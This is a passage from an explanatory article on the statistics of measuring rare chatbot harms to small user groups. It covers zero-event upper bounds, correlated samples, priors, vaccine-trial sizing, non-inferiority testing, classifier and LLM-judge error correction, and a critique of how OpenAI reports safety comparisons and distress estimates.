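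Suppose the service collects 300 harmless conversations from 30 members of the group, ten from each, and ρ is 0.1. A *beta-binomial* model, in which every user has their own harm rate, gives an upper bound of 1.4%, compared with 1.0% if the conversations were independent. Under this model, a group with a true harm rate of 1% would produce 300 harmless conversations 12% of the time, compared with 5% under independence. The beta-binomial model is a better method than using the effective sample size in the formula for the upper bound. The design effect here is 1.9, so the effective sample size is about 158 and the formula gives 1.9%. Kaur advises against this calculation because the exact bound is defined for a whole number of independent trials and the design effect only corrects a variance.

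That calculation needs a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a sample with no harmful conversations because there is no variation to divide between and within users. The service has to take ρ from earlier data in which harm did occur, or assume the worst case, in which each user's conversations all turn out alike. The 300 conversations then amount to 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5%. A developer can avoid needing ρ by counting users instead of conversations. If 299 randomly chosen members of the group have no harmful conversations, the share of members who meet any harm is below 1% at 95% confidence. If each member contributes the same number of conversations, the harm rate per conversation is also below 1%, whatever the value of ρ.

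The same problem arises when testers sample many responses to each test prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. Even a within-prompt correlation of 0.171 reduced the effective sample size to about 1,716, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals chatbots mention by name, collected 2,400 answers, 20 per prompt. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.258, they were equivalent to 407 independent answers.

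More responses to the same prompts soon stop helping. As m grows, the effective sample size per prompt approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.258 the limit is about 3.9 per prompt, so unlimited answers to the same 120 prompts would have raised the total from 407 to only about 465. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs of coding tasks, so unlimited runs of one task are equivalent to at most 1.7 independent runs. Repeated scoring has the same limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same items ten times, and on one benchmark the ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. None of these correlations comes from harm to a rare group, so a developer shouldn't copy them into a safety calculation, but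 they show that correlation sometimes matters more than the nominal sample size.

### What a prior adds

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the harm rate before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the *posterior*, which does support statements such as "the rate is below 1% with 95% probability". The usual prior for a rate is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen b harmless conversations and a harmful ones. When a is 1 and all n observed conversations are harmless, the 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(b + n)), the same formula as before with b extra harmless conversations.

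A flat prior, which treats every harm rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, has b = 1 and lowers the bound for the service's 100 clean conversations only from 2.95% to 2.92%. With b = 99, which corresponds to an expected harm rate of 1%, the service needs 200 clean conversations from the group instead of 299 to bring the bound below its ceiling. The smaller sample could be legitimate if earlier tests of similar models on the same group justify the prior.

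With b = 999, the expected rate is 0.1%, the same as the rate outside the group. The bound is then 0.3% before the service has looked at any conversations from the group and 0.27% after 100 clean ones, so it comes almost entirely from the prior. Anyone can check for this by calculating the bound from the prior alone. If it is already below the ceiling, the group would have passed without the clean sample. This prior also assumes what the study is supposed to test. An update can raise the group's rate a hundredfold without changing anyone else's, so the rate among other users is weak evidence about the group's rate.

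Choosing a prior meant to contain no information doesn't remove the difficulty. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that the standard "noninformative" priors give widely different results when no events have occurred. For the service's 100 clean conversations, the flat prior gives a bound of 2.9%, while the Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), also common, gives about 1.9%. The Jeffreys bound is lower because that prior puts more weight on rates near zero, and a clean sample does little to offset this.

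Winkler and colleagues prefer priors that openly use existing knowledge. In their main example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent for X-rays without a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Winkler and colleagues take that as the expected rate for the new agent, assign a 95% probability to the rate being below 0.75%, and obtain a posterior bound of 0.11%. Their prior is sensible for a doctor who has reason to think the two agents are alike, but a sceptic without that reason need not accept it.

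Winkler and colleagues also show that an upper bound can be the wrong input for a later calculation. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her estimated chance of having the disease was 1.8% when the false-positive rate was set to the rule-of-three bound, but 5.3% when it was set to the average of a posterior based on expert advice. The supposedly cautious bound overstated the rate of false alarms and so understated the danger to the child. They therefore recommend reporting the whole posterior. A developer making a public safety claim could report the posterior next to the bound from the group's data alone, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance comes from the prior.

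### How medicine sized a trial to a rare harm

Vaccine developers have had to size studies to detect a harm far rarer than 1%. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999 after surveillance linked it to intussusception, a blockage that occurs when one part of the bowel slides into the next. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 10,000 infants. *Rotavirus Vaccines*, a review, puts the risk between one in 4,670 and one in 9,474, and notes that the trials before licensing had shown signs of the problem but lacked the statistical power to demonstrate it.

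Most new vaccines reach the market with safety data from 5,000 to 10,000 people, according to Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. If a vaccine causes one extra case of intussusception per 10,000 infants, a trial that vaccinates 10,000 infants has a 37% chance of including no extra case. A single extra case would prove little, since some infants develop intussusception without any vaccine.

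When Merck tested its own rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, it therefore designed the trial around intussusception. Heyse and colleagues, most of them at Merck, describe the design. Half the infants received a placebo so that Merck could measure the background rate. If the vaccine was harmless, Merck expected only about eight cases among 60,000 infants in the weeks after a dose. An independent board reviewed each confirmed case as it arrived and could recommend stopping the trial if cases among vaccinated infants crossed a limit fixed in advance. At the end, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the relative risk (the risk with the vaccine divided by the risk with placebo) had to be 10 or lower. Otherwise, Merck would add infants in groups of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000.

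In Merck's simulations before the trial, a harmless vaccine had a 94% chance of passing, and a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% to 91% chance of crossing a stopping limit. The trial needed one extra group and ended with about 70,000 infants. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports six cases of intussusception among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 who received the placebo, all within 42 days of a dose. The estimated relative risk was 1.6 (confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4).

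That interval is wide. Given five cases in the placebo group, a relative risk of 6.4 would mean about eight extra cases per 10,000 infants, several times RotaShield's excess, so the final criterion alone could not have ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's. The trial's power to detect such a risk came largely from a separate stopping limit that Merck had set for the first week after vaccination, when most of RotaShield's cases had appeared. A developer who knows where a harm is likely to occur, for example late in long conversations, could gain power in the same way by planning a separate test of that part of the data beforehand.

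Even Merck's trial of RotaTeq, with 70,000 infants, left smaller risks undetected. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* (Burke, Tate and Parashar, 2021) explains that the trials of RotaTeq and its competitor Rotarix could not detect an excess of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, below one in 10,000. Studies of routine use in several high- and middle-income countries later found one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants for both vaccines. Health authorities kept recommending them because the benefits were much larger. Merck's trial took four years, whereas a chatbot with ten million conversations a day would have 70,000 from a group with a 0.1% share within a week, though its developer would still have to find and score them.

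## Why "no significant difference" does not show that a group is safe

An upper bound describes one harm rate, but many safety claims compare the group's rate with that of other users, or a new model's rate with that of the model it replaces. Developers often support such a claim by reporting that they found no statistically significant difference. A difference is *statistically significant* if the probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large is below a set threshold, usually 5%. A small study will rarely detect a significant difference even when the two rates are far apart, so readers need to know how large a difference the study could have detected.

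### How much data a comparison takes

Call the two harm rates p₁ and p₂, and suppose each sample contains n independent conversations. The standard error of the estimated difference, meaning its typical chance variation, is then √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. Estimates scatter around the true difference, so they clear that line 80% of the time only if the true difference lies another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting the true difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

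n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

For harm rates of 1% and 0.5%,

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.004975) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,670 conversations in each sample.

A one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction, needs about 3,680 conversations in each sample. Smaller differences require much larger samples. For example, telling 1% from 0.75% takes about 21,800 conversations in each.

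When one sample is much smaller than the other, it determines almost all of the uncertainty in the gap between their rates, because each sample contributes p(1 − p) divided by its own size to the gap's variance. Suppose the harm rate in the running example is 1% in the group's 100 conversations and 0.1% in the other 99,900. The standard error of the gap is 0.995 percentage points. If the service discarded 98,900 of the outside conversations, the standard error would rise only to 1.000 percentage points.

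The same thing happens when planning a study. To detect a rate of 1% in the group against 0.5% outside it, with 80% power, the service needs:

| Conversations from other users | Conversations needed from the group |
|---|---|
| 4,670 | 4,670 |
| 10,000 | 3,680 |
| 100,000 | 3,160 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,110 |
| Unlimited | 3,110 |

More data on other users cannot bring the last column below about 3,110 conversations from the group. If the group's share is 0.1%, a random sample would need 3.1 million conversations to contain that many.

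*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows that an audit needs the fewest conversations in total when the number sampled from each side is proportional to that side's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). In this case, 59% of the conversations would come from the group, which reduces the total only slightly, from 9,340 to about 9,080. The calculation assumes that conversations from the group are no harder to obtain than others.

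Singh and colleagues also let the auditor tolerate some gap and test whether the true gap is larger than that. The denominator of the formula then becomes the square of the difference between the true gap and the tolerance. If the tolerance is half the true gap, the auditor needs four times as much data as with a tolerance of zero.

### What a non-significant result is worth

The service in the running example knows the outside rate of 0.1% almost exactly. If the group's rate were the same, its 100 conversations would include at least one harmful one 9.5% of the time and at least two 0.5% of the time. A test at the 5% level therefore flags the group only if at least two of its conversations are harmful. If the group's true rate is 1%, ten times the outside rate, the test flags it only 26% of the time. The true rate would have to be about 3% for the test to flag the group 80% of the time.

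The non-significant result is only weak evidence that the group is safe. The result has a probability of 74% if the group's rate is 1% and 99.5% if the rate is 0.1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.74. An auditor who began at even odds between the two rates should still give the higher rate a probability of 43%.

The label "no significant difference" also applies to two results that support opposite conclusions. A sample with no harmful conversations is 0.40 times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 0.1%, so it favours the lower rate. A sample with exactly one is four times as likely at 1% as at 0.1%, so it should make the auditor more worried.

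Public safety tests also have low power to detect changes in rare harms, even before anyone divides the results by group. Kaur calculated the power of eight test sets to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. It ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely cited sets, had 22.6% and 18.7%. These figures match a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give SafetyBench about 47%. The calculation describes what tests of these sizes can detect, because Kaur assumed the harm rates and two of the sets don't measure harmful responses (XSTest covers excessive refusals, and SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions). Four of the eight sets had adequate power to detect a fall from 8% to 4%.

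Medical audits do look at groups separately, but the groups quickly become small. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) audited models that predict clinical risk for 16 diseases. It used synthetic patients, so its results are about auditing and not about real disparities in care. It divided the patients by 15 characteristics, such as income and age, and by three combinations of characteristics, which produced 78 groups. The median group had 308 patients in the test data, and the smallest had 30.

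Roy and colleagues looked for gaps in error rates, and say that about 8,000 patients per group are needed to detect a gap of five percentage points with 80% power. But their simulations show 73% power at 8,000 patients and 88% at 12,000, so the requirement is about 9,500. No group had even 8,000. Their separate column of smallest detectable gaps is hard to reconcile with these figures, since it implies that about 850 patients would be enough, though the median group is well short of that too.

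The average gap between age groups was 11 percentage points, and it was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. Roy and colleagues calculate that the smallest gap they could reliably detect for age was 33 points, and they decline to conclude that the models treat age groups equally. The gap for race was 27 points and was significant for 11 diseases, while the gap for food security was only 18 or 19 points but was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group contained only about nine patients with the disease, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group. Significance depended on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap, so ranking these characteristics by significance would not show where the gaps were largest.

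### Testing "no worse" directly

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference unless the data show otherwise, so a developer with little data gets the answer "no difference" by default. A *non-inferiority test* instead assumes that the new model is worse by at least a fixed amount, the *non-inferiority margin*, and the developer may claim "no worse" only if the data rule that out. To check this, the developer calculates an upper bound on the worsening and sees whether it is below the margin. Merck applied a similar rule to its rotavirus vaccine, requiring the upper limit on the relative risk to be 10 or lower. Singh and colleagues suggest reversing the hypotheses in this way for internal audits, where the aim is to conclude that a model is fair.

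Suppose the current model is harmful in 0.5% of the group's conversations. The service tolerates 1%, so it sets the margin at 0.5 percentage points. If the new model is in truth exactly as safe as the old one, an 80% chance of showing that it is no worse requires

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × (0.005 × 0.995) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 2,460

conversations from the group for each model. The formula uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 because only a worsening counts. At a group share of 0.1%, the service would have to draw about 2.5 million random conversations per model.

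The two kinds of test can disagree in either direction. In each row below, the observed harm rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, and the bounds use the same normal approximation as the formula:

| Group conversations per model | Harmful, old and new | Significant difference? | Upper bound on the worsening | "No worse" at a margin of 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 and 6 | No | 0.64 points | Not shown |
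| 3,000 | 15 and 18 | No | 0.41 points | Shown |
| 100,000 | 500 and 600 | Yes | 0.15 points | Shown |

In the last row the new model is almost certainly worse, but by an amount the service had already decided to accept.

With the running example's 100 conversations per model, the service can't come close to meeting this standard. Even if neither sample contained a harmful conversation, the results would still be compatible with an increase in the harm rate of up to 2.95 percentage points. If the old model's sample had no harmful conversations, the new model's would need at least six for Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for small counts, to find a significant difference at the 5% level.

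The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because any result would pass with a wide enough margin. Statistical methods can't determine how wide the margin should be. Singh and colleagues suggest that auditors setting a tolerance for gaps consider how much inequality existed before the model was introduced, for example under the existing standard of medical care. That is a reasonable starting point, but for severe harms the ceiling on the group's own rate seems a better guide.

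Small increases in harm can also add up across releases if each model only has to be no worse than the last. Five releases that each add 0.2 percentage points could all pass, and together they would raise the group's harm rate from 0.5% to 1.5%. Comparing every release with the same old model, or keeping the 1% ceiling as a separate requirement, prevents this.

### Why a significant gap is often exaggerated

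Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the running example, the test flags the group only if at least two of its 100 conversations are harmful, an estimated rate of at least 2%. If the true rate is 1%, every significant result overstates it by at least a factor of two. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this a type M error, for magnitude.

The exaggeration disappears as power grows. For a true rate of 1% in the group and a known rate of 0.1% outside it:

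| Conversations from the group | Harmful ones needed for significance | Power | Average estimate when significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 26% | 2.4% |
| 300 | 2 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 99% | 1.0% |

Smaller problems are harder to detect, and the test overestimates them more when it does detect them. With 100 conversations and a true rate of 0.5%, the test reaches significance 9% of the time, and the average estimate in those cases is 2.2%, more than four times the true rate.

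This can mislead a developer who finds a gap and tries to fix it. Suppose the developer flags the group at an estimated harm rate of 2.4%, makes a change to the model that has no effect, and draws a new sample. The developer should expect an estimate of about 1%, and could easily conclude that the change had removed more than half of the harm. To measure a fix's effect, the developer needs fresh samples from both the old model and the new one.

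Small groups can also show large gaps by chance, whether or not anyone tests them for significance. The largest gap Roy and colleagues report is 70 percentage points, for combinations of race and insurance. The smallest of those groups had about three patients with the disease, so detecting one more or one fewer could change its detection rate by 33 points. Roy and colleagues had not planned tests for the combinations and do not claim the gaps as findings. Comparing many groups and picking the largest noisy gap inflates the estimate further.

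A confidence interval at least shows readers how imprecise an estimate is. If two of 100 conversations are harmful, the estimated rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%, which includes the true rate of 1%.

### How OpenAI words its comparisons

A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's safety tests at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced, a June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. It reports that Sol performed "comparably (i.e., no statistically significant difference)" in every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content. OpenAI built these tests from difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores do not estimate harm rates in ordinary use.

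The card gives no number of test items for any of these categories, although it does for several capability tests, such as 350 questions on virology. To three decimal places, all six models' extremism scores match fractions with a denominator of 53, and their hate scores match fractions with a denominator of 57, which suggests that the tests had 53 and 57 items. If so, the fall in the extremism score from 0.943 to 0.906 means five unsafe responses instead of three. By the formula for two proportions, a test with 53 items per model would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsafe responses only if the rate went from about 6% to about 24%. If both models answered the same items, a paired analysis could detect somewhat smaller changes, but it would still miss large ones.

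The card's new tests for users under 18 show the problem more clearly, and without any need to guess the number of items. On eating disorders, the share of safe responses rose from 0.635 for the June model to 0.808 for Sol, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences in these tests. A fall from 0.808 to 0.635 would not have been significant by the same standard, so OpenAI could have called a model "comparable" even if it nearly doubled the rate of unsafe responses to teenagers on this topic.

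A simple test would miss a difference of that size only if each model were scored on about 50 or fewer independent items. But one of the older models scored 0.637, which is not a possible score on 50 pass-or-fail responses. OpenAI may have sampled several responses to each of a few dozen prompts or used a stricter test, but it does not explain this in the card.

The card does report that the share of safe messages in simulated conversations about self-harm fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI released the model, saying that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments and would keep investigating why the results disagreed. The online result is itself a failure to find a difference, and OpenAI gives neither a sample size nor a margin for it. If the experiment covered ordinary traffic, only a small fraction of the conversations would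 have involved self-harm.

The same wording recurs in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company extended in September to cover two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Luna scored higher than its predecessor in five of the six under-18 categories. It scored lower in the sixth, self-harm, but OpenAI describes the decline as not statistically significant. The card gives 95% intervals for some other results, such as Luna's 73.8% refusal rate on one set of attacks seeking dangerous biological help (69.1% to 77.9%). With an interval for the change in the under-18 self-harm score, a parent could see how large a decline the test had failed to rule out.

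In October, OpenAI released new versions of both models for ChatGPT, with their own card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), reports that Luna's under-18 score for emotional reliance fell to 0.734, from 0.927 for the GPT-5.6 version that free users had before. Roughly, this test checks whether the model lets teenagers become too emotionally dependent on it. The article also reports lower scores on tests for self-harm, gore and sexual content.

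About 55 independent items per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in emotional reliance. A fall from 0.927 to 0.900 would still mean over a third more unsafe responses, but detecting it with the same power would take about 1,700 items per model.

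## Detecting the group and the harm with imperfect classifiers

The calculations so far assume that the service knows which conversations come from the group and which are harmful. But few users say that they are fourteen or in a manic episode. In practice, a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories, infers group membership from what people write, and an LLM judge often decides whether the response did harm. Two numbers describe the accuracy of such a detector: its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged.

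### How false flags dilute the group

Suppose the service's classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. It flags 90 of the group's 100 conversations and 0.1% of the other 99,900, or about 100. Only 90 of the roughly 190 flagged conversations, or 47%, belong to the group.

If the group's true harm rate is 10%, nine of its 90 flagged conversations are harmful. The 100 outsiders have a harm rate of 0.1%, so they add about 0.1 of a harmful conversation. The rate among all flagged conversations is

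(9 + 0.1) ÷ 189.9 = 4.8%,

less than half the true rate. A group with a harm rate of 2%, twice what the service tolerates, would appear to sit exactly at the 1% ceiling.

The dilution depends mostly on specificity, because outsiders outnumber members by about a thousand to one:

| Specificity (sensitivity 90%) | Flagged conversations | Share that belong to the group | Apparent harm rate if the true rate is 10% |
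|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,089 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 190 | 47% | 4.8% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 90% | 9.0% |

Dilution also makes a result with no observed harm look stronger than it is. If all 190 flagged conversations are harmless, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the harm rate. But only 90 of them come from the group, so the bound for the group is about 3.3%.

Reviewers can remove the outsiders quickly, since reading the 190 flagged conversations at two minutes each takes about six hours. Finding the ten members that the classifier missed is much harder, because their conversations make up one in 10,000 of those left unflagged. If reviewers spend 100 hours reading 3,000 unflagged conversations and find nobody from the group, the upper bound on the group's share of unflagged conversations is 0.1%. That still allows about 100 missed conversations, so the classifier's sensitivity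 could be as low as 47%.

### Estimating how common the group is

False flags also inflate the group's apparent size. The classifier in the example flags 0.19% of conversations, nearly twice the true group share of 0.1%. In general,

measured share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Rogan and Gladen solved this equation for the true share in 1978:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

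With the example's numbers, (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ 0.899 gives 0.1%, as it should. But the service has to know the classifier's error rates, and a small mistake about specificity ruins the estimate:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated group share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.100% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.113% |
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.156% |
| 90% | 99.85% | 0.044% |
| 90% | 99.8% | −0.011% |

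A ten-point error in sensitivity changes the estimate by about an eighth, while an error of 0.05 points in specificity changes it by more than half. The estimate in the last row is impossible because a share can't be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a negative share whenever the measured share is below the assumed false-positive rate.

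Measuring a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,400 human-labelled conversations from outside the group, or more than 500 hours of reading. If people label that many random conversations, they could count the group's members among them, and this count would be slightly more precise than the corrected estimate.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to measure how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest's engineers tune the labelling model mainly to avoid false positives, and they treat any sudden rise in violations as suspect until experts have checked the most influential cases, because labelling errors push rare rates upwards. They apply the Rogan-Gladen correction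 when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, it is more than half the measured rate. Pinterest's false positives are mostly borderline content, so an inflated figure still reflects something users might dislike. The same may hold for a crisis classifier that flags people who are distressed but not in danger, but their harm rate could differ from the group's.

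### Correcting a judge with human labels

An LLM judge that scores harm makes the same two kinds of mistake. Suppose the service has correctly identified 10,000 conversations from the group, and 1% of them are harmful. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, for an apparent harm rate of 1.9%. If the service instead applies this judge to the 190 conversations from the membership classifier, both classifiers' errors affect the result. A group with a true harm rate of 1% then appears to have a rate of 1.5%, and a group with a true rate of 0.1% appears to have 1.1%, so it is hard to tell an ideal result from one at the ceiling.

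*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge using a small random sample that people also label. If people label another 1,000 of the group's conversations and find ten harmful ones, while the judge flags 19, the judge has overcounted by 0.9 percentage points in this sample. The service subtracts 0.9 from the judge's 1.9% and estimates a harm rate of 1.0%. This estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, because the human sample directly measures the judge's net error. A poor judge does make the estimate noisier, and a tuned version called PPI++ reduces that noise by giving the judge less weight when its labels match people's less closely.

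Alternatively, the service can use the human labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and apply the Rogan-Gladen formula. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. With their formulas, one can calculate how many human labels each needs, compared with using human labels alone. The table assumes a harm rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and unlimited conversations for the judge to score:

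| Judge's specificity | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 670% | 486% | 87% |
| 99% | 136% | 109% | 58% |
| 99.9% | 24% | 20% | 19% |

In the first two rows, using the judge with either untuned method is worse than ignoring it. Without the judge, people would need to label about 1,520 of the group's conversations to estimate a harm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, which takes 51 hours. With the tuned method, a judge with 99% specificity reduces this to about 880 labels and 29 hours, and one with 99.9% specificity reduces it to about 290 labels and ten hours.

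The smallest of these samples, with 290 conversations, is less reliable than the formulas suggest. The judge misses a tenth of the harm, which amounts to one in every 1,000 conversations, and the sample has a 75% chance of containing none of these. If it contains none, the correction subtracts the judge's false alarms but doesn't add back the harm it missed. As a result, the estimate is usually a little too low and occasionally much too high.

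Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out how accurate a judge must be for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, its error rate must be roughly below the harm rate, so below about 1% for a harm rate of 1% and below about 0.1% for a harm rate of 0.1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough, although one was on an easier benchmark.

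Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved more generally that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no such correction can more than halve the number of human labels needed. Their savings in practice were even smaller. Judges can be very accurate on clear-cut harms, so the limit does not always apply, but a developer should measure the judge's accuracy on the group before counting on any savings.

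When harm is rare, the Rogan-Gladen method has an advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs a human-labelled sample that resembles real traffic. A random sample of 1,000 conversations contains only about ten harmful ones. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays correct when the human-labelled set contains far more harm than real traffic, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A developer could therefore measure sensitivity on several hundred harmful conversations collected elsewhere, provided the judge detects them at the same rate as harmful conversations in real traffic.

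That condition can fail when a developer compares two models. Suppose the old and new models are both harmful in 1% of the group's conversations, but the judge's specificity is 99% for the old model's responses and 98.5% for the new one's, perhaps because the new model writes in a different style. If the developer corrects both results with the old error rates, the new model's harm rate appears to be 1.56%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in practice on biology exam questions. The judges were much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate one higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, which requires some of the labour that sharing them was meant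 to save.

A judge that flags nothing is the hardest case to interpret. If it clears 300 of the group's conversations, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 1% divided by the judge's sensitivity, which gives 1.1% for a sensitivity of 90% and 5% for a sensitivity of 20%. A sensitivity of 20% is realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge used commercially to monitor AI agents that handle transactions, and its sensitivity was about 20% when measured over patterns of failure. Without human labels to establish the sensitivity, a flag rate of 0% gives no upper bound on the true harm rate.

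### When the missed members are the harmed ones

Removing the outsiders from the flagged conversations corrects the harm rate only if the classifier finds harmed and unharmed members equally often. It may miss more of the harmed members, which would make the measured harm rate too low. For example, a user who hints at suicide in slang may get a poor response because the model misses the hint, and the classifier may miss it for the same reason. If the classifier also reads the model's replies, a message with a crisis hotline makes a well-handled conversation easier to recognise. The bias could also go the other way, because a conversation that goes badly may become longer and more explicit, and so easier to detect.

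Suppose ten of the group's 100 conversations are harmful, and the classifier finds five of these and 85 of the 90 harmless ones, giving it a sensitivity of 90%. If reviewers then discard every conversation from outside the group, they are left with five harmful conversations in 90, or 5.6%, when the true rate is 10%. If the classifier instead finds all ten harmful conversations and 80 of the harmless ones, its sensitivity is still 90%, but the reviewers get a rate of 11.1%.

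More data does not remove the bias from members the classifier misses. If it finds 90 of 100 members and none of them were harmed, the ten it misses could all have been harmed, so the group's harm rate could still be 10%. Without an assumption about the missed members, the upper bound on the harm rate can fall below 1% only if the classifier's sensitivity is above 99%, no matter how many harmless conversations are observed.

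Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for medical algorithms in *De-Biasing the Bias*. Health records often lack reliable information on race, so analysts infer it from patients' surnames and neighbourhoods. Wastvedt and colleagues show that the bias in a group's measured rate depends on the average error in inferred membership among people who had the outcome and the average error among people who did not. By their formula, errors on harmless conversations account for more than four-fifths of the gap between the true 10% and the apparent 4.8% in the running example. Most of these errors are false flags.

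An analyst can't calculate either average without knowing who really belongs to the group. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore propose a *sensitivity analysis* (unrelated to a detector's sensitivity), in which the analyst chooses a plausible range for each error, calculates the group's rate at the extremes, and reports the whole interval. Choosing the ranges takes judgement, but readers can see them and disagree. Reporting a single corrected figure hides the assumption that the errors are unrelated to harm.

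### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress. It also estimated how far an update to GPT-5 had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines:

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
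| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added. The last column gives relative changes, measured in production traffic, since the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI does not give the rates before or after, so a reader can't tell how often a user in crisis received an undesired response.

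OpenAI says in a footnote that it had to balance *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, against *recall*, another name for sensitivity, and accept some false positives to get useful recall. It compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

One in 10,000 is also the share of messages that OpenAI reports for psychosis and mania. At that share, only 8% of the messages flagged by the classifier from the running example would be true positives. A classifier with a specificity of 99.99% would flag one in 10,000 messages even if no user had symptoms. False positives could distort the figures for users even more. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, and each user sends 100 messages a week, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 messages would wrongly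 count 0.1% of users. OpenAI does not publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the shares for false positives, so the true shares could be well above or below the published ones.

OpenAI warns that the estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and user population change. It also says that small differences in measurement can greatly affect numbers this low. A later figure of 0.05% for psychosis and mania would therefore not show that fewer users were experiencing either.

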